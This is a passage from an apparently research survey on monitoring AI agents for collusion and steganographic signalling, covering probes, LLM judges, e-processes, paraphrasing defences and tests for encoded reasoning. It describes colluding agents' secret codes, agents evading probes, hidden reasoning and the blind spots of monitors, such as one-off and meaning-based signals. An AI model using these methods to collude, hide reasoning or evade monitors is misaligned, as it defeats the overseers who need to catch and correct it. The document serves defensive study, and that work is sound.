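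*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested an e-process on a related problem, in which a compromised server running a language model could leak secrets through its choice of tokens. The model's owner can replay each prompt on a trusted server with the same random seed and compare the results. But small numerical differences between machines also cause mismatches. On the four models tested, between 41% and 87% of honest responses contained at least one mismatch. The e-process therefore used mismatches that numerical differences could not easily explain, and combined the evidence from successive responses.

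Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set the overall chance of a false alarm at no more than 1% and ran 1,000 simulated streams of 250 responses for each test. A simpler alarm, which went off at the first token it classed as dangerous, gave a false alarm in at least 98% of honest streams, while the e-process gave none. The e-process detected an attacker who did not know the random seed in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 responses, depending on the model. An attacker who knew the seed could leak data more slowly and avoid detection in several settings, and on one model the e-process never detected this attacker. The guarantee about false alarms depends on the prompts, the model and the serving software staying as they were during calibration.

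### One signal in a long stream

A one-off signal multiplies an e-process's score only once. In the experiment by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, an alarm required a score of 200, but their settings limited the factor from any one response to about 9.4. It therefore took at least three responses to raise an alarm from the starting score, however suspicious each one was.

The limit is tighter still in a simple test that Angelopoulos and colleagues use to detect when a stream is no longer exchangeable. The monitor calculates a conformal p-value for each message by comparing it with all earlier ones. In one version of the test, it then multiplies its score by 2(1 − p). A single message can at most double the score, so it takes at least seven messages to reach 100. An operator can use the test to detect that a calibration has gone out of date, but not to determine whether the cause is a new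 task or collusion.

A monitor could place larger bets, for example by multiplying its score by 1,000 whenever a message looks more suspicious than 99.9% of honest ones. To keep the average factor for honest messages at 1, it would have to multiply by zero after every other message. The first ordinary message would reduce the score to zero permanently, a mistake that Ramdas and colleagues call "betting the farm".

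To look for one signal anywhere in 1,000 messages, the monitor could instead divide its starting score into 1,000 equal parts and use each message to multiply one part. A single message would have to multiply its part by about 100,000 to bring the total to 100. Since the average multiplier for honest messages cannot exceed 1, at most about one honest message in 100,000 can have a multiplier that large. This is roughly the same as giving each message its own threshold with a false-alarm rate of 0.001%. An e-process lets the monitor keep checking without losing its false-alarm guarantee, but it does not strengthen weak evidence from a single message.

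A longer stream does not help the monitor if the agents choose a new convention independently for each signal and the average over conventions matches the cover distribution. Ville's inequality then applies to the signals as it does to honest messages, so the chance that the score ever reaches 1/α is still at most α.

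## Tests of transcript readers and activation probes on colluding agents

A calibrated threshold limits false alarms, but only experiments can show how many colluding agents a monitor catches at that threshold. Two studies from 2026 tested monitors on language-model agents that the researchers had set up to collude. Rose and colleagues built NARCBench, a set of test tasks, and used it to compare activation probes with language-model judges. Mohsin and Rahman reused some of its scenarios and added control cases, which suggest a different interpretation of the probes' high scores.

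### The NARCBench tasks

The probes' training data comes from committee discussions in which four agents discuss two options for three rounds and then vote. There are 50 scenarios from 17 fields, each with a collusion run and an honest run. In the collusion runs, two agents have secret instructions to push the weaker option, and they first agree on a plan in a private channel that the monitor doesn't see. In one scenario, a hospital committee decides which of two patients gets a liver. The evidence slightly favours a teacher, but the colluders must argue for a retired executive because the hospital's largest donor wants that outcome.

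Rose and colleagues kept 36 of the 50 runs in which a pair of agents was told to collude. They dropped runs in which the pair did not both vote for their target or showed no sign of coordination. They also tried to keep the probes from learning shortcuts. For example, they told some honest agents to argue aggressively, so that the probes could not identify colluders by forceful language.

A second group of tasks tests the same probes in other settings. Colluding agents try to get a security flaw through code review or a software release, promote a stock, slant a research report or a news story, or add a biased entry to a knowledge base. The six task families have 72 runs in total, and the agents are honest in half of them.

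The third task, a blackjack game, comes closest to the prisoners' problem. Two of the four players form a card-counting team. One keeps a running count that shows whether the remaining cards favour the players, and signals it through casual table talk. The other adjusts their bets to match. Each pair invents a new code in private before the game. In one game, a question meant the count was negative, a plain statement meant it was neutral, and an enthusiastic remark meant it was high. The task includes 20 games with a team and 20 without.

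The team uses its code in all eight hands of each game, so the blackjack task tests new conventions that agents repeat, which are easier to detect than one-off signals. The codes often worked badly. The correlation between the count and the second player's bets averaged 0.42, compared with roughly zero for everyone else, but it ranged from −0.88 to 0.95 in individual games. Rose and colleagues kept the weak games because they found that the players were still trying to use their code.

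The bets may be a reliable clue to collusion, even though Rose and colleagues designed the text of the table talk not to be one. Their instructions told honest players to bet between $15 and $75. In the three codes they quote, the second player bets nothing when the count is negative and between $150 and $250 when the count is high. The instructions also told players to end each message with their bet, so the judges could probably see these amounts. A rule that flagged every bet above $75 might have found many of the teams without decoding the table talk.

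### Language models as judges

Rose and colleagues asked two language models to judge the blackjack games. Some judges received only a description of the card-counting threat. Others also saw examples of card-counting games, which used different codes from those in the test. A final pair saw examples from the committee task instead, the same material the probes were trained on.

| Judge | Help given | Team games flagged (of 20) | Honest games flagged (of 20) |
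|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description of the threat | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description and card-counting examples | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Committee examples | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description of the threat | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description and card-counting examples | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Committee examples | 11 | 0 |

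Without help, neither judge was useful. Qwen flagged almost nothing, and Claude flagged every game, including the honest ones. A third model, Gemma-4 31B, flagged all 20 team games and 19 of the 20 honest ones.

Claude's perfect score with card-counting examples shows that a transcript reader can catch a code it hasn't seen before. But Claude had seen other codes of the same general kind in the same game, and it could compare eight hands. With examples of a different kind of collusion, it missed nine of the 20 teams. An operator who doesn't know what sort of scheme to expect is closer to the second case.

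Twenty honest games are also too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. A judge that flags 14% of honest games in the long run would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of these 20.

### From agents' scores to a group alarm

A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. Rose and colleagues recorded these at the end of each agent's public messages, in five layers near the middle of the model. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish colluders from honest agents in the committee runs. Its learned weights define a direction, d, along which the two groups differ. For a new agent with activations z, the score is the sum of those numbers weighted by d:

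s = z · d

A higher score, s, means that the agent's internal state looks more like a colluder's. A group alarm needs one number for all four agents, and Rose and colleagues compared five ways to get it:

- Peak Suspicion takes the highest of the four scores.
- Deception Split subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.
- Asymmetry Probe trains a classifier on the scores' average, range and variance, together with the split.
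- Sorted Concatenation puts the agents in order of their scores and trains a classifier on all their activations.
- Activation Alignment ignores d and measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another.

If the four scores are 4, 1, 1 and 0, the peak is 4 and the split is 2.5 − 0.5, or 2. If an unfamiliar task raised every score by 3, the peak would rise to 7 but the split would stay at 2. But the split assumes that exactly two of the four agents are colluding.

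The probes had no training on blackjack. The table shows their AUROCs on that task for the four models that played the agents.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1-32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Deception Split | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Sorted Concatenation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
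| Activation Alignment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

The best method on each model reached 0.99 or 1.00, but an operator has to choose a method before seeing the results. On GPT-OSS-20B, only Activation Alignment did well, and it was the only method that had scored below 1.00 on that model's committee task. An operator who relied on the committee results would have picked one of the other four. Rose and colleagues argue that no single method is likely to be best everywhere, because the best method depends on how many agents collude and how strongly collusion affects each agent's score.

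The probes did less well on the six other families of tasks, where average AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.93 depending on the model and method. On Llama, the best method had a recall of 38% at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 100% on blackjack. Mohsin and Rahman reanalysed the released data for these tasks and found that the best method for each model had a recall of 17% to 23% at that rate. They add that the recall figures are rough because the data contain at most 36 honest runs, so a 1% limit allows no false alarms.

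The probes found a hidden code more easily than planted software flaws. Rose and colleagues suggest this is because encoding and decoding signals changes how agents process the same text. A simpler possibility is that the probes detected the card counters' instructions, which listed words to avoid and warned that the pit boss read everything. These instructions were still in the model's input when the researchers recorded its activations.

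### Agents that refuse to collude

Every NARCBench colluder had instructions to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could get a perfect score by recognising the instruction, whatever the agent did. To test this, Mohsin and Rahman added refusers, agents that receive the same instruction and private invitation as the colluders, plus a sentence stating that they have decided not to take part.

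The new benchmark has 2,500 committee episodes, with three to eight agents in each, and 1,476 episodes in which a review board decides whether to accept a software change. The main committee test has 1,000 collusion attempts and 1,900 episodes in which the monitor should not raise an alarm. Those 1,900 include refusers, ordinary honest groups, agents that coordinate in private for a legitimate reason, agents that openly declare a preference, and groups under open pressure to save money. Qwen3-14B plays every agent in these episodes.

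Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe on this data using the NARCBench method. Its AUROC for separating colluders from refusers was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. They also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of agents that coordinated for a legitimate reason, but only 19% of ordinary honest agents. A classifier with no access to the model separated colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUROC of 0.88, using only features such as message length and speaking order.

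A monitor's performance also depends on whether it runs before or after the vote. The colluders succeed when they all vote for their target, so a monitor that runs after the vote can detect successful collusion by checking the result. A rule that flagged any episode with a vote for the target had an AUROC of 0.99, but it can't be used before the vote. Two language-model judges had AUROCs of 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

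Mohsin and Rahman therefore compared monitors before the vote and counted every attempt, whether or not it succeeded. They also trained a stronger probe, using refusers and the other innocent groups as negative examples. The test episodes used only scenarios and instruction wordings that were absent from this probe's training data.

| Monitor | Recall at 1% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained by the NARCBench method | 6% | 0.78 |
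| Qwen3-14B as judge | 10% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned language model as text classifier | 18% | 0.72 |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 20% | 0.68 |
| Mistral-Small-24B as judge | 25% | 0.67 |
| Probe trained with refusers | 86% | 0.99 |

AUROC can be a poor guide to how a monitor performs at strict thresholds. In the first row, the NARCBench method ranked episodes better than any of the text monitors but caught the fewest attempts.

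### What the public messages contain

The text monitors had little to find, since in 57% of the committee attempts no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. The colluders planned in the private channel and did not need to hide a code in their public messages to carry out the plan. The low recall therefore shows how poorly a text monitor performs when agents coordinate outside the messages it reads, but it is weak evidence about how well one would detect a hidden code.

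To test how much the public record could reveal, Mohsin and Rahman had a language model label which option each message supported, then trained a classifier on every agent's position in every round. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the classifier caught 5% of collusion attempts and none in which the colluders stayed quiet about their target. The stronger probe caught 77% of these quiet attempts. Most quiet attempts failed, which makes them less harmful, but an operator would still want to know about them.

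Mohsin and Rahman describe the 5% as an upper bound on what a monitor could learn from the agents' public positions. A monitor can learn more from the text, since two text classifiers and a judge caught 18% to 25%. The extra information must have come from tone, hedging or choice of evidence. A better reader might find more, which could narrow the gap between probes and text monitors.

### Instruction or decision

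The stronger probe separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00, but it could have done this by detecting the sentence about refusing. Mohsin and Rahman removed the instructions and private messages from the agents' input and ran the same public messages through the model again. The AUROC fell to 0.61. It fell less in three other tests, to 0.75 on the software task and to 0.77 and 0.80 with two larger models. Part of the drop could have occurred because the probe was not trained on input with these parts removed.

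If the scores of colluders and refusers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.61 corresponds roughly to a recall of 3% at a 1% false-alarm rate. Under the same assumption, an AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to a recall of 83% at that false-alarm rate, close to the 86% that the probe reached in the main test.

In some episodes, the colluders ignored their instructions and neither made a private deal nor voted for the target. The probe still flagged 59% of these episodes, compared with 90% of episodes in which the colluders acted on their instructions and 5% of episodes with refusers. The probe seems to respond mainly to an instruction that the agent has not explicitly rejected, and only partly to what the agent does.

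Mohsin and Rahman then tried to train a probe on the decision to collude. They gave agents the collusion instruction and told them they could choose whether to follow it. By the broadest definition, 1,802 agents joined in and 560 refused. Because all of them had the same prompt, a probe trained to separate the two groups could not rely on the instruction. This decision probe distinguished joiners from refusers in new scenarios with an AUROC of 0.98. When the instruction was removed from the main test, its AUROC for distinguishing colluders from refusers was 0.73, so the activations contain some information about the choice.

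The decision probe is much weaker as an alarm, catching 19% of committee attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Adding more kinds of honest agent to its training data, including some that could choose whether to coordinate for a good reason, raised this to 45%. Its worst false alarms came from honest agents that had agreed on something in private. Training it on more joiners did not help, which suggests that the problem is a weak signal or the choice of negative examples.

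### A goal without an instruction

If probes mostly detect instructions, they might miss an agent that acquired its goal in training. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by fine-tuning a copy of the model on colluders' replies, with the instructions removed. They trained a second copy the same way on honest coordinators' replies. When the first copy played the colluders, it voted for the target 96% of the time, although nothing in its prompt mentioned collusion. The honest copy and the original model never voted for it.

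The probe trained with refusers separated the colluding copy from the honest one with an AUROC of 0.995, and 0.991 on messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for the target. This is the study's best evidence that a probe can detect something other than an instruction. The evidence is limited because the test covered only ten scenarios, and the probe might have detected a trace of the colluders' style that fine-tuning left in the weights.

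The alarm threshold did not carry over from the main test. At the threshold that gave 1% false alarms there, the probe flagged every group with the colluding copy, but also 21% of groups with the honest copy and 28% of those with the original model. The decision probe gave no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding groups. A milder form of the same problem caused the false-alarm rates of 2.5% and 4.0% reported earlier, when the stronger probe was moved between the committee and software tasks. That probe still ranked episodes well in those tests, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.99.

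### Why a probe might catch a new signal

An agent that sends a one-off signal uses a new code, but its internal state may resemble that of earlier colluders, because it too is choosing its words for a purpose it conceals. If so, a probe trained on the earlier colluders' activations could flag the agent without any information about the code.

This is compatible with the earlier limit on unknown conventions, which covers only what the monitor observes. For a monitor that has both the message x and the internal state z, the average likelihood ratio splits into two factors:

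Q̄(x, z) / P(x, z) = [Q̄(x) / P(x)] × [Q̄(z given x) / P(z given x)]

A new convention, chosen so that the average matches the cover distribution, fixes the first factor at 1 but does not affect the second. If a probe flagged 86% of signalling agents and 1% of honest ones, an alarm would be 86 times as likely with a signal as without one, even if the agents used the code only once. But if only ten in a million messages carried signals, the probe would still raise more than 1,000 false alarms for each true one.

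A probe can also detect collusion without seeing it repeated. In a version of the committee test that checked for collusion after every round, the stronger probe caught 93% of attempts, usually in the round when the instruction arrived. That speed would help against a one-off signal, but the timing also fits the evidence that the probe detects the instruction. Two agents can share a convention without being instructed to collude. If their code comes from an old order for Lisbon that only they remember, their input may contain no instruction for the probe to detect.

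Probes that respond to instructions are still useful because an operator might not notice an instruction hidden in an email or web page that an agent reads. Mohsin and Rahman trained a word-frequency classifier on the agents' instructions and private messages, and it caught 49% of committee attempts, compared with 86% for the probe. The probe detected the instruction in wordings that the simpler classifier missed.

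The sender may also not be in the internal state that a probe was trained to detect. An agent told that a remark about rain is a routine courtesy, for example, would have nothing to conceal. Mohsin and Rahman cite work by Kristiyan Haralambiev in which a model trained to believe in its harmful goal evaded probes. Agents that know about a probe may also be harder to catch. When Mohsin and Rahman warned agents that a monitor was reading their internal states, recall fell from 87% to 71%, and to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade the monitor. Most scores had simply shifted downwards, so a new threshold recovered much of the loss. In a smaller test, Rose and colleagues told agents that they were being evaluated, and the AUROCs of four of their five methods fell by 0.03 to 0.07.

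These agents were only following a prompt, and training a model against the probe could have a larger effect. But there is some evidence that an agent that suppressed what the probe measures might also collude less well. When Mohsin and Rahman erased the probe's direction from colluders' activations while the colluders were writing, the share of successful attempts fell from 41% to 26%. Erasing a random direction had no such effect, so colluders seem to make some use of whatever the probe measures.

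Neither study tested a one-off signal. The blackjack teams repeated their codes, and the committee colluders had a private channel, so they did not need a code. A closer test would give two agents a convention to use in a single message and compare them with agents that know the convention but do not use it.

### Collusion that nobody requested

All the probes above were trained on agents that researchers had told or invited to collude, so they might miss collusion that arises in other ways. Both studies tested this in an environment designed by Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang. Two agents review each other's work over ten rounds, but a fault limits message length, so neither can send enough of its work for the other to check properly. Some agents approve the work anyway.

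Rose and colleagues recreated this environment with Qwen3-32B and found collusion by at least one agent in 229 of 480 rounds. Claude Sonnet 5 read the agents' reasons for their verdicts and their later reflections, and found the collusion stated in only two of the 229. Probes trained on the committee task did poorly. Sorted Concatenation had an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64, while the other three methods were close to 0.5.

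These results are hard to interpret because Rose and colleagues do not know whether the agents colluded deliberately or just judged badly. An agent that carelessly approves unchecked work has no plan to collude that it could write down or that a probe could detect. The figure of two in 229 therefore does not measure how often agents conceal collusion.

Mohsin and Rahman got a very different result on the episodes that Shi and colleagues had released. A bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and ignores their order, had an AUROC of 0.89 because the agents discussed their collusion openly. The probe, applied without retraining, had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

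The two studies reach different conclusions about how openly agents collude in this environment. This could be because they used different sets of episodes, or because Claude was looking for explicit statements in particular parts of the transcript, whereas a word-counting classifier can use any word that is more common in collusive episodes. But the probe's failure is a serious problem for the idea that colluders share a recognisable internal state. If such a state existed and the probe had learned it, the probe should have found these agents at least as easily as the quiet committee members. It may instead have learned a state specific to agents that carry out, or have been trained to imitate, a secret assignment.

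In a further attempt to study uninstructed collusion, Rose and colleagues simulated the message board from the Hugging Face incident in 1,152 runs with four agents each. Only four agents posted a solution for the others to use, too few for a firm conclusion. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, and Rose and colleagues treat them as exploratory.

### Internal states as readable text

Interest in internal monitoring is growing partly because transcripts may be getting less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes safety tools it can use soon. One reason is a concern that models will do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI reported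 a similar trend, finding GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

A newer kind of tool might not need labelled examples of collusion, as probes do. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. One turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not write this down.

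An investigator could in principle use such a description to look for a hidden purpose behind a single suspicious message. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations and does not directly reward truthful explanations. A private meaning for one word might also contribute so little to the activations that leaving it out of the description would barely reduce the accuracy of the reconstruction. Lindsey writes that the concern about unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations.

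## Rewriting messages before they are delivered

An operator can have a trusted language model, the paraphraser, reword every message before delivery, so that the receiver gets only the reworded version. Motwani and colleagues classify a monitor that does this as active. Unlike a monitor that raises alarms, the paraphraser doesn't have to decide which messages carry a signal. It also needs no record of past signals, so it works as well on the first use of a code as on later uses.

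The warden could do this to the prisoners' word-counting code, in which an odd number of words sends a 1. If he rewrites both versions of the letter about the sister's visit as "Expect my sister on Sunday", the other prisoner counts five words and reads a 1 whichever version his accomplice wrote. This destroys the signal even if the warden doesn't know that anyone is counting words. If the signal had been the day of the visit, his rewrite would have preserved it.

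### What an ideal paraphraser removes

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) defines an ideal paraphraser as one whose output preserves the original message's meaning in context and depends on nothing else about the message. The paraphraser also has no access to the secret that the sender wants to convey. Two messages with the same meaning therefore produce the same restatement, or the same probabilities for each restatement if the paraphraser chooses at random.

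Let s be the hidden signal, m the meaning of the sender's message and r the restatement. If R(r given m) is the probability that the paraphraser writes r for a message that means m, then

P(r given s) = sum over m of P(m given s) × R(r given m)

In a wording code, the signal affects only the phrasing, so P(m given s) is the same for every signal, and so is the right-hand side. The receiver can therefore only guess the signal, even with the secret key and unlimited computing power. This holds no matter how often the agents have used the code.

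In a meaning code, P(m given s) changes with the signal, so a receiver who can work out the meaning from the paraphrase can decode the signal as well as before. For example, if a remark about rain means "sell", the paraphraser may turn it into a remark about wet weather, but the receiver will still sell.

Anyone building a real paraphraser has to decide which differences between messages count as meaning. For example, a warehouse report might list late deliveries and damaged goods in either order. A paraphraser that always sorts the list alphabetically stops the order from carrying a signal. But if the agent had put the more urgent problem first, sorting would also remove information that an honest reader needed.

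### The limit on what survives

Motwani and colleagues prove that under ideal paraphrasing, the capacity of the hidden channel is at most the semantic entropy, the entropy of the sender's choice of meaning. They assume that a model first picks a fact to express, with probabilities that depend on the situation, and then picks words for that fact. Together, the two steps must give each text the same probability it has in the model's ordinary output. The ideal paraphraser breaks the link between the sender's words and the delivered words, so only the choice of fact can carry information.

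Denamganaï derives the same limit from a chain that runs from the signal to the message, its meaning, and then the restatement. Each step can lose information about the signal but cannot add any, so the restatement carries no more information about the signal than the meaning does. That amount is at most the entropy of the meaning.

In the earlier warehouse example, ideal paraphrasing removes the 3 bits carried by the phrasing and leaves at most the 2 bits carried by the choice of facts. The theorem covers only the text, so the 1 bit carried by the timing also survives if the paraphraser forwards each report as soon as it arrives.

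The theorem sets a maximum, so it does not by itself show that a meaning code will work. Motwani and colleagues think that agents could never reach the maximum on average, because practical hiding schemes are imperfect and texts can be ambiguous. For example, "She has wings" might describe a bird or be a metaphor, so the receiver cannot always recover the intended fact.

The limit also depends on the entropy of the model's usual choices. An agent that nearly always reports the same one of two facts has very little semantic entropy, but it could send a whole bit by choosing between them equally often. The limit therefore holds only for agents that keep to their usual choices of meaning. Other agents can send more, but they also distort the cover distribution, and a detector can look for that distortion.

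A paraphraser could try to remove meaning codes by changing a message's meaning as well as its wording. Motwani and colleagues warn that this can harm the agents' work, partly because sender and receiver end up with different records of what they have said. The paraphraser would also need to know a lot about the task. If an agent reorders its jobs because of an event the paraphraser cannot observe, the paraphraser cannot tell whether the new order is necessary or a signal.

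### How much real paraphrasers remove

In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) measured how much hidden information survives a real paraphraser. They built six schemes for hiding random bits in a model's answers to general requests and mathematics questions. In most tests, GPT-4 wrote the coded answers and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased them. They then used a decoder to try to recover the bits, and a judge to compare the quality of the answers before and after paraphrasing.

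Several schemes carried multiple bits per answer before paraphrasing. Afterwards, schemes almost always carried fewer than two, which Roger and Greenblatt summarise as at most 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the schemes that harmed answer quality most still carried more than one bit.

Roger and Greenblatt wanted to stop models from hiding long chains of reasoning, and a rate of 3 bits per kilobyte would make such hiding nearly useless. That rate is much less reassuring for a one-off signal, because a 300-byte message can still carry 0.9 bits, almost enough to choose between "sell" and "wait". A rate per kilobyte may even understate the risk for short messages, because some of the schemes put all their hidden bits in the opening words and could have carried as many in a shorter answer.

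The averages can also hide occasional leaks of a whole message. Roger and Greenblatt estimated capacity from how often the decoder recovered a hidden message perfectly. By their formula, a 30-bit message that arrived intact one time in 15 would count as only about 1.6 bits. An operator worried about a single leaked secret would care more about that one success than about the average.

Denamganaï reports that Mathew and colleagues, in work published in 2025, found one-bit codes that receivers decoded correctly more than 90% of the time after paraphrasing. This does not contradict the earlier limit. If the two values of a bit are equally likely and the receiver gets each right 90% of the time, the bit conveys

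1 − [0.9 log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 log₂(1/0.1)] ≈ 0.53 bits

Paraphrasing can rule out long hidden messages and still let a simple instruction through nine times in ten. In a one-kilobyte answer, such an instruction conveys far less than 3 bits of information per kilobyte.

One difficulty is that the paraphraser has to be trustworthy. Roger and Greenblatt argue that it must be too weak to read and preserve the hidden information. But a weak paraphraser may not understand a text well enough to rewrite it safely. In a computer program, for example, it may flag the order of two commands as a possible signal but be unable to determine whether they can be swapped. It may also recognise a suspicious choice but be unable to replace it, as in Roger and Greenblatt's example of a large prime number in a cryptographic program.

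An invented acronym causes a similar problem, because the paraphraser may keep it in case it is real. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising text that is unusually hard to paraphrase, such as an explanation that uses an obscure example where a standard one would do. They tested a simple version by having a model score how suspicious each answer looked. This exposed the most blatant acronyms, but a more careful acronym scheme still transmitted an average of 2 bits without a penalty.

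Roger and Greenblatt also tried a paraphraser that saw the original question and kept only the information relevant to it. This can remove some meaning codes. For example, it would probably delete a remark about rain from a report on software, which an ideal paraphraser would keep. It would have less effect on a signal carried by the choice between two relevant facts. They used ordinary models with written instructions and left training specialised paraphrasers to others. Later work includes a paraphraser trained to lower the steganographic gap, a measure of how much more a reader who knows the code can learn from a message than one who doesn't.

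### What rewriting costs

Every honest message must be paraphrased too. In Roger and Greenblatt's tests, paraphrasing reduced the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on general requests by 8%, as judged by GPT-4. The loss on mathematics questions was very small, but for these the judge rated how good the reasoning seemed, not whether the final answer was correct. When GPT-3.5 could see the question while paraphrasing GPT-4's mathematical reasoning, the result kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5.

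Roger and Greenblatt estimated that using the cheaper model to paraphrase GPT-4 would add about 5% to the price and 50% to the delay. These estimates date from October 2023, and the balance between price and speed may be quite different for current models. Roger and Greenblatt expected little loss from paraphrasing in fields such as programming or medicine, where a large model is useful mainly for its insights, and more in poetry or editing, where the exact words matter.

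A more recent test gives some idea of how often rewriting alters the meaning. Denamganaï had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, paraphrase short remarks between sellers in a simulated market. A judge found that the paraphrases kept the meaning of all 80 remarks in one batch and 151 of 160 in another. The first letter of each remark carried the code, and paraphrasing changed that letter in 76 of the 80 remarks in the first batch and all 160 in the second.

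The nine apparent failures may not all be real. In a check before the experiment, the judge failed to recognise three of 16 pairs of remarks with the same meaning. But it could also have overlooked real failures, because it was the same model as the paraphraser and may have been prone to the same mistakes. A stronger paraphraser might do better on such short remarks, but long technical messages offer more opportunities for error.

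Even a low error rate matters when signals are rare. If 1% of paraphrases changed the meaning, paraphrasing a million messages would distort about 10,000 of them, perhaps to block ten signals. Paraphrasing also doesn't alert the operator to attempted collusion, though an operator who keeps the original messages can study them later.

Rewriting is harder to test on a model's own reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning in a scratchpad before they answer, and a paraphraser could replace each paragraph before the model continues. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (Roger, 2025) tried this in an exploratory experiment and found that it seemed to distract the model. Even without paraphrasing, asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks reduced its accuracy on mathematics problems by 7%. A fall in accuracy after rewriting is therefore weak evidence that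 the original wording contained a code.

### Retraining on paraphrased reasoning

Anthropic uses a different test to look for encoded reasoning. A model that encodes its reasoning hides steps in its choice of words and uses them later, so it is both sender and receiver. Roger and Greenblatt showed that a model can learn to do this. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to start its answers with one of 18 sentences, each standing for an election year that the model had to work out from a user's biography. The model then used the year to infer the user's politics. Its answers agreed with the user's views 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it answered without an intermediate step. Starting with a random sentence from the list did not help.

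The test for encoded reasoning has four steps:

1. Collect examples of the model's written reasoning.
2. Have another model paraphrase them.
3. Train one copy of the base model (the version before the company taught it to reason this way) on the original reasoning and another copy on the paraphrases.
4. Compare the two copies' accuracy on a set of problems.

If the model relies on information in its wording, the copy trained on paraphrases should do worse. Roger tested this with 10,000 correct solutions to math problems, written by an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and paraphrased by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two copies had nearly the same accuracy. Models trained instead to leave the scratchpad empty, or to count from 1 to 3,000 in it, did poorly, so the written reasoning helped by more than just giving the model room to compute.

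Anthropic repeated the test for Claude Mythos Preview, which it described in a system card in April 2026. It used 9,000 mathematics transcripts and had Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrase the reasoning. The two copies again performed very similarly. *Section 4b*, a set of notes on the system card, puts the accuracy of both at about 86.4%, compared with 16.3% for a copy with an empty scratchpad.

Anthropic concludes that information lost in the paraphrasing did not meaningfully contribute to the model's performance, and that people can probably understand most of what the model uses in its scratchpad on mathematics tasks. It adds that the model may still leave out information a monitor would need. Because the test takes a lot of resources, Anthropic ran it on reasoning from an earlier version of the model. It expects similar results from the final version, since encoded reasoning would probably emerge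 gradually and most of the relevant training was already done.

Readers of Roger's post raised several objections. One was that a paraphrase might translate a code instead of destroying it. If a numbered list always meant that an equation would follow, and the paraphraser turned every numbered list into a bulleted one, the second copy could learn the translated rule. Roger accepted that this could happen, but noted that the paraphraser had standardised much of the text and varied the rest at random. He thought it very likely that paraphrasing had broken at least a fifth of any such links. On that assumption, a rough limit is

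accuracy due to encoded reasoning ≤ gap between the copies / share of the code destroyed

Dividing the small observed gap by one fifth gives about 7 percentage points, while written reasoning as a whole added more than 50. Roger said a gap of about 5 points in a future model would worry him a lot, because encoded reasoning might then account for much of the benefit.

Another reader pointed out that a model may have little reason to hide its reasoning on mathematics problems, especially when it has plenty of space to write. Roger agreed that the test was worth repeating with shorter scratchpads. The same reader suspected that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might recognise a code used by a closely related model and preserve it when paraphrasing. Roger thought this unlikely but was curious about results with other paraphrasers. He was more worried about codes based on meaning, which paraphrasing would not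 remove, but he guessed that current models used them as little as codes based on wording.

Anthropic's more recent *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, suggests a reason to keep looking. Its contents list no section on encoded reasoning, but it reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

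The retraining test is poorly suited to one-off signals in any case. A signal meant for another agent does not help to solve a mathematics problem, so losing it would not reduce accuracy. Even a code that helped with one problem would appear in only one of 9,000 training transcripts, so the copy trained on the originals would have a single example to learn from. The effect on the results would also be too small to notice, because chance alone typically changes the number of correct answers by about 13 when a copy answers 1,500 problems with 86% accuracy.

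Adding more one-off codes would not help, for the same reason that labelled past signals do not help a monitor. If each of the 9,000 transcripts used its own randomly chosen code, the copy trained on the originals would have no common rule to learn, and the test would show no gap between the copies.

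## Testing how the receiver responds

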